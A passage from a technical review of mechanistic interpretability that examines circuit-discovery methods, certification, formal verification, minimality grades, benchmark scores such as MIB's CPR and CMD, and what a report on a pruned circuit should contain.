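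A direct comparison would apply the overlap penalty to the copying task while requiring each circuit to match the full model's predictions under resampling. If low-overlap pairs no longer appeared, the apparent variety would come mostly from the lenient test. Edge Pruning has a stricter target and its circuits overlap more, which suggests that at least some of the variety comes from the lenient test.

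If such pairs survived, researchers could test them on prompts where the possible rules predict different answers, such as sentences that repeat the right name as well as the wrong one. They could also swap the intermediate values that each circuit is supposed to compute, both between the circuits and in the full model. If the circuits made the same errors and their values were interchangeable, that would be evidence for one mechanism. If they made different errors, and the full model responded to each proposed intermediate value as predicted, that would be evidence for several.

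### Certifying a circuit against changes to the data

Certified Circuits, the method of Anani and colleagues, deals with the narrower problem of keeping a circuit stable when the dataset changes slightly. It works with any search that returns a yes or no for each component:

1. Make 1,000 random samples of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on each sample and count how often it keeps each component.
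3. Include a component if a statistical test shows that its true share of yes votes exceeds a threshold τ, and exclude it if its share of no votes does. Otherwise abstain, which in practice leaves the component out.

The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula follows from a short argument. If two datasets differ in r examples, the sampling deletes all r of them with probability pʳ, and what remains is the same for both. A component's share of votes can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, and solving for r gives the formula.

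The settings for image classifiers, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1. A component with 96% of the votes could then drop to 56% after one image changes, which keeps its majority but puts it below the 95% threshold. The paper's theorem states that the decision at the threshold stays the same, but the proof shows only that the component keeps its majority.

The method selected from 3,840 channels in ResNet-101, 9,216 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. On GPT-2 Small it certified circuits against 8 to 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts. Certifying against the largest numbers of changes required deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, leaving an average of one prompt per sample. About 37% of these samples would be empty, so the guarantee also depends on how the program handles an empty sample.

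Repeated certification gave nearly the same circuit. Over 40 seeds and 100 image classes, the average IoU on ResNet-101 was 0.973. But the seeds changed only which images the program deleted from a fixed dataset, so the score doesn't measure agreement between independently collected datasets. A radius of 1 doesn't cover that case either, because another researcher's 50 photographs of crocodiles could all be different.

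The certified circuits were also smaller. On the John and Mary task, they reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for EAP-IG alone. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ResNet-101's certified circuits averaged 95% accuracy, against 83% for uncertified ones and 78% for the full model. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7%, so the circuits don't reproduce the full model's behavior.

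On ResNet-101, certification took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, because the program scored each image once and reused the scores in every sample. A method that trains a mask can't do this, because it has to train a new mask on every sample.

A circuit can be stable without being the only one. If ACDC always visits A first in the toy network, it removes A and keeps B on every sample, so certification includes B and excludes A by a unanimous vote. If the search instead picked between them at random, each would get about half the votes, and the method would abstain on both, leaving the circuit with no detector.

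### Proving faithfulness for a whole region of inputs

Formal verification fixes the circuit and proves something about its outputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it to replace a sample of test inputs with a continuous region, such as every image whose pixels differ from a reference image by at most a small amount. They define two guarantees:

- Input robustness: with the complement fixed at chosen values, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's for every input in the region.
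- Patching robustness: on each reference input, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full model's when the complement takes the activations produced by any input in the region.

The check for input robustness joins the full model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier program then tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, a second input supplies the activations of the components outside the circuit.

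Suppose the activations of A and B in the toy network can vary independently between 0.9 and 1, while D stays at 1. The full model always outputs 5. A circuit made of B and D, with A set to zero, outputs 4b + 1. This equals 5 at the clean input, where b = 1, but falls to 4.6 when b = 0.9, so testing only the clean input would miss the error. The circuit is robust at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.1.

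The proof applies only to the stated region, and a small region around familiar images excludes many changes that matter to people, such as a new background. Verifiers often bound the outputs instead of calculating their exact range, so they may fail to prove a guarantee that is true. Hadad and colleagues tested vision models that are standard in verification research. Anani and colleagues describe these as small models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and tiny photographs, much smaller than GPT-2 Small.

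Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four grades of minimality. Their example has six components and two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂. The components compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which simplifies to x₂.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
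| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the model is smaller | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit still contains unnecessary components, because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out and can be removed together. One pass of a greedy search doesn't guarantee even local minimality. The search has to keep rechecking the remaining components until it can't remove any of them, which can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the model's size. A binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs only a logarithmic number of checks.

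Local minimality would imply subset minimality if adding components could never spoil a faithful circuit. Whenever a group could be removed safely, any single member of it could be too. But in real models, adding a negative head can make a circuit less accurate.

None of the four grades guarantees a unique circuit. In the example, the circuits {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} are both subset-minimal and share no components. In the toy network, A alone and B alone each meet even the strictest requirement when everything else is resampled from the corrupted input.

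## What should a report on a pruned circuit contain?

Several circuits can pass the same tests, so readers can check a claim about one of them only if they know how the researchers chose it and what they compared it with. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) measures how much conclusions shift when such details change and lists what researchers should report.

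### An overlap that came from breaking ties

Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four of their nine tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q. The other five combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". A program generated the prompts from fixed rules with random names, so differences between circuits couldn't come from a change in the task.

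They extracted three graphs from each model:

- The core circuit contains only attention outputs and MLP neurons, and still predicts the right step when the other candidates are ablated.
- The extended support graph adds the components through which those parts read, route and write information.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest set they tried, taken from the top of a ranked list, that keeps the prediction error within a budget.

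They then compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero. For each task, they listed the ten attention heads with the most selected connections in each model and calculated the IoU of the two lists. They did the same for groups of connections that are in the same layer, join the same types of component, and have the same role in the single-rule and combined tasks.

| Comparison | Prompts both models solved | Near misses |
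|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups, all equally likely | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| Random groups, high scorers more likely | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The figure of 0.666 came largely from how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the program chose between them by their position in the numbering, which favored the same heads in both models. Random tie-breaking removed nearly all the overlap, although the graphs and scores stayed the same. The original figure had looked like strong evidence that the models share heads, because random lists drawn from the same candidates averaged only 0.199 and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.586 to 0.748. But that interval covered only variation between tasks and prompts, and the tie-breaking rule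 was the same for all of them.

For groups of connections, whether the overlap is significant depends on the baseline. On the prompts both models solved, the overlap exceeds the uniform baseline by a barely significant margin (p = 0.04), but it is not significantly above the baseline that favors high scorers (p = 0.32).

Despite the low overlap, both models followed the same broad path through different components in one example that Sheng and Fu drew. Heads with different numbers can also perform the same function in two training runs. High overlap can be uninformative too. Two extractions from the same sparse model had an overlap of about 0.8, but random groups scored 0.75 to 0.77.

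### Thresholds, controls and the list

The error budget also affected which models had the largest pruning graphs. These were the models first trained on all nine tasks when the budget was 0.04, but the models first trained only on single-rule tasks when it was 0.08 or more. Only 30% of the graphs met the budget of 0.04, and 71% met 0.12, so a report should give the error reached as well as the budget.

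Another test kept only the circuits for the single rules that a combined task needs. In the dense model, the core circuits for these rules preserved 92.6% of the correct predictions. Circuits for the wrong rules preserved 77.4%, and random sets preserved 29.8%. A score of 77% would therefore be far above the random control, but it would not be evidence that a circuit contains the right rules. Sheng and Fu suspect that the tasks' shared format helps the wrong circuits.

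Claims about these circuits apply only to prompts in the original format. The models answered 95.8% of ordinary test prompts correctly but scored below 3% on each of four variations, such as stating the goal first.

Sheng and Fu conclude that a study should state:

- which graph it reports;
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold;
- how it scores components and breaks ties;
- the random baseline;
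- whether a head's query and key count as one node or two;
- the level at which it compares circuits, such as heads or groups of connections;
- any negative controls and boundary tests that limit the claim.

The list doesn't name the ablation separately, although changing the ablation can completely alter a faithfulness score. The evidence behind it comes from one family of synthetic tasks and models with at most eight layers, so the effects may be larger or smaller for other tasks and models.

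### A benchmark that fixes the choices

The benchmark *MIB* standardizes most of these choices across methods. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. Its models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known circuit. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted counterpart, and the final scores come from prompts that entrants can't see.

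Let f(k) be the baseline-adjusted faithfulness F of a method's circuit when it keeps a share k of the edges. The benchmark's two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help the model give the right answer, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Circuits that exceed the full model's logit difference improve CPR but worsen CMD. For example, if a method's circuits recovered 120% of that difference at every size, its CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD 0.2.

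The benchmark measures f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. Random circuits get a CMD of about 0.75 in most tests, which is the area expected if they recover nothing with up to half the edges and everything only at full size (0.5 + 0.25).

Small circuits hardly affect the CMD. A method that recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upward would get a CMD of 0.015, better than the 0.02 to 0.03 that the leading methods get on IOI in GPT-2 Small. In that model, 1% of the edges is about 320. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence that a circuit small enough to draw is faithful, and researchers who present one should also report f at its exact size.

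Among the methods tested for the benchmark's launch, EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Measuring every edge by exact patching was not reliably better. On IOI, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. It was slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and measuring edges one at a time may also poorly predict the effect of removing many at once. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly, partly because the benchmark counts every outgoing edge of a node toward the circuit's size.

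*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight later methods from three teams. One team averaged the edge scores of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning, which raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data, and improved how the circuit was assembled from the remaining edges. Its CMD was as low as 0.01 on IOI, but reached 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner. The averaging method has results for only three of the eleven combinations of task and model, and nobody compared running times.

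A high CPR is not evidence for the behavior claim. A value of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' preference for the right name was about 2.4 times as strong as the full model's. A method's CPR and CMD may also describe different circuits. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, which implies an average distance between f and 1 of at least 2.2, but its CMD, which measures that distance, is 0.04. The two scores must come from different selections of edges, so the method's name alone doesn't identify the circuit. Probably one selection ranks edges by signed score and the other by absolute score.

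A separate track of the benchmark tests the mechanism claim by using interchange interventions to check whether part of a model encodes a stated variable. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one and 30 + 47 doesn't, so moving the carry signal from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1, distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases at the best layer and 54% on average across layers, so reporting only the best layer would make the explanation look stronger.

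More flexible methods in the shared task scored higher on some other variables, but Arad and colleagues warn that these methods can learn a variable that the model doesn't use.

### A toolkit with six checks

Software can make thorough reporting easier by running several tests on the same circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe *CircuitKIT*, which their company, Lexsi Labs, released with 13 search methods and six checks:

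- Patching: does the circuit preserve the behavior when the rest of the model takes corrupted activations?
- Ablation: does it do so when the rest is set to zero or to an average?
- Stability: do new samples of prompts give the same circuit?
- Robustness: does the patching score survive rewording and other kinds of corrupted prompt?
- Baselines: does the circuit beat random and weight-magnitude selections of equal size?
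- Generalization: does it work on a related task?

An optional seventh check repeats the search and measures how consistently changes based on the circuit have their intended effect.

The checks often disagree. For example, an EAP-IG circuit for IOI in Gemma-2-2B scored 1.00 under patching and 0.24 under zero ablation. The circuits in these tests kept about 70% of the nodes, so a high patching score is less impressive than it would be for a small circuit.

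In another test, Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct uses to refuse harmful requests. Under patching, the circuit they found recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. Under zero ablation, it scored −2.61, meaning the isolated circuit leaned toward complying.

### Using circuit scores to compress a model

A faithful circuit can also be a poor guide to what can be deleted. Seth and colleagues used different scores to choose which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to remove, then tested the pruned models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unpruned model answered 75.5% correctly and had a perplexity of 11.05 on ordinary text.

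| Score used to choose the parts | Accuracy retained | Perplexity after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (general compression score) | 102.7% | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit (trained circuit mask) | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP (variant of EAP-IG) | 92.7% | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| CD-T (circuit method without gradients) | 50.2% | 1,406.6 |
| Weight magnitude | 50.1% | 3,335.1 |

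A report should give raw accuracy and the chance level next to any percentage of accuracy retained. Here, retaining half the accuracy means answering 38% of questions correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. EAP-IG retained 57.1%, or about 43% correct, which is also below chance. Its pruned model still had the lowest perplexity in the table, so it had kept more of its general ability to predict text than of its ability to answer these questions.

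Across ten scoring methods, higher patching faithfulness was associated with lower retained accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and the direction of the relationship changed between tasks in the team's wider study. The ranking in the table could also change.

Other uses gave different results. When the team stored less important parts at lower numerical precision, accuracy had a positive relationship with ablation faithfulness (0.73) but no significant relationship with patching faithfulness. Retraining only the parts a circuit marked as important gave no larger gain on average than retraining random parts. A claim that a circuit helps with compression or retraining therefore needs its own test, separate from those for the behavior, dependence and mechanism claims.

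### Where published advice conflicts

Advice differs on how many ablations to use in activation patching. *MIB* scores circuits with a single ablation, which substitutes activations from matched corrupted inputs, whereas Seth and colleagues recommend several. A single procedure suits a benchmark because it compares methods under equal conditions. For one circuit, researchers can name a main ablation in advance and report the others next to it, which prevents them from picking the most flattering score afterward.

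Recommendations also conflict over circuit size. *MIB* averages over many sizes so that the choice of threshold can't favor a method, whereas Sheng and Fu want the threshold stated. A report can satisfy both by plotting faithfulness against size and marking the reported circuit on the curve.

*MIB* follows Zhang and Nanda in using the logit difference as its metric. Reporting the KL divergence as well covers the words that the logit difference ignores, but averages of either metric can still hide the full model's mistakes. The benchmark's track for variables discards prompts that the model gets wrong. This is reasonable for explaining right answers, but the claim must then be limited to those answers.

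Statistical advice conflicts on when a circuit should pass a test. In some of the tests by Shi and colleagues, a circuit passes unless there is evidence of a problem, whereas Sheng and Fu warn that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none. A stricter approach is to decide in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, and accept the circuit only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

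Researchers also disagree about unstable edges. Discarding edges with inconsistent signs may have helped one team in the shared task match the full model more closely. But the results of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggest that an unstable edge may be one of several interchangeable parts rather than noise. Publishing how often each edge appeared lets readers examine both possibilities.

Sheng and Fu's list is a recommendation, while the *MIB* leaderboard sets requirements only for its own entrants. In the shared task, Arad and colleagues required entrants to submit either importance scores or nine circuits of specified sizes for each combination of model and task. The organizers then calculated faithfulness themselves on the hidden prompts.

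### A worked reporting table

The table applies this advice to the toy network's circuit of A and D. Ablation here replaces an activation with its value on the corrupted input. "Synthesis" marks entries that combine several findings and that no single source states as a rule.

| Claim | Item | What to report | Circuit of A and D | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Details | Prompts, corrupted inputs, metric and ablation; circuit size, selection rule and tie-breaking | Equal numbers of clean and corrupted inputs; output y; two of four components, chosen by hand | Sheng and Fu for selection and ties; *MIB* for inputs and metric; ablation: synthesis |
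| Behavior | Tests | Match with the full model at several sizes and under several ablations, including on its mistakes | 5 on clean inputs and 1 on corrupted ones, as in the full model | *MIB* for sizes; Seth and colleagues for ablations; Zhang, Geng and colleagues for mistakes |
| Behavior | Refuted if | The mismatch exceeds a limit set in advance | Not refuted by this test | Synthesis |
| Dependence | Details | What replaces the circuit's activations; how the control sets were drawn | A and D take their corrupted activations | Sheng and Fu for the baseline; replacement: synthesis |
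| Dependence | Tests | Ablate the circuit in the full model, then random sets of equal size and circuits for other tasks | Output on a clean input stays at 5 | Shi and colleagues for random sets; Li and Subramani for other tasks |
| Dependence | Refuted if | The behavior survives, or suffers no more than under the controls | Refuted, because B still detects the cue | Synthesis |
| Mechanism | Details | What each part computes, and what counts as a node | "Only A carries the cue" | Geiger and colleagues for the explanation; Sheng and Fu for the nodes |
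| Mechanism | Tests | Swap activations in the unmodified full model; try new prompts on which rival explanations disagree | Give A its corrupted activation in a clean run; the prediction is 1 | Geiger and colleagues for swaps; new prompts: synthesis |
| Mechanism | Refuted if | The full model departs from the predictions by more than a limit set in advance | Refuted, because the output is 5 | Synthesis |
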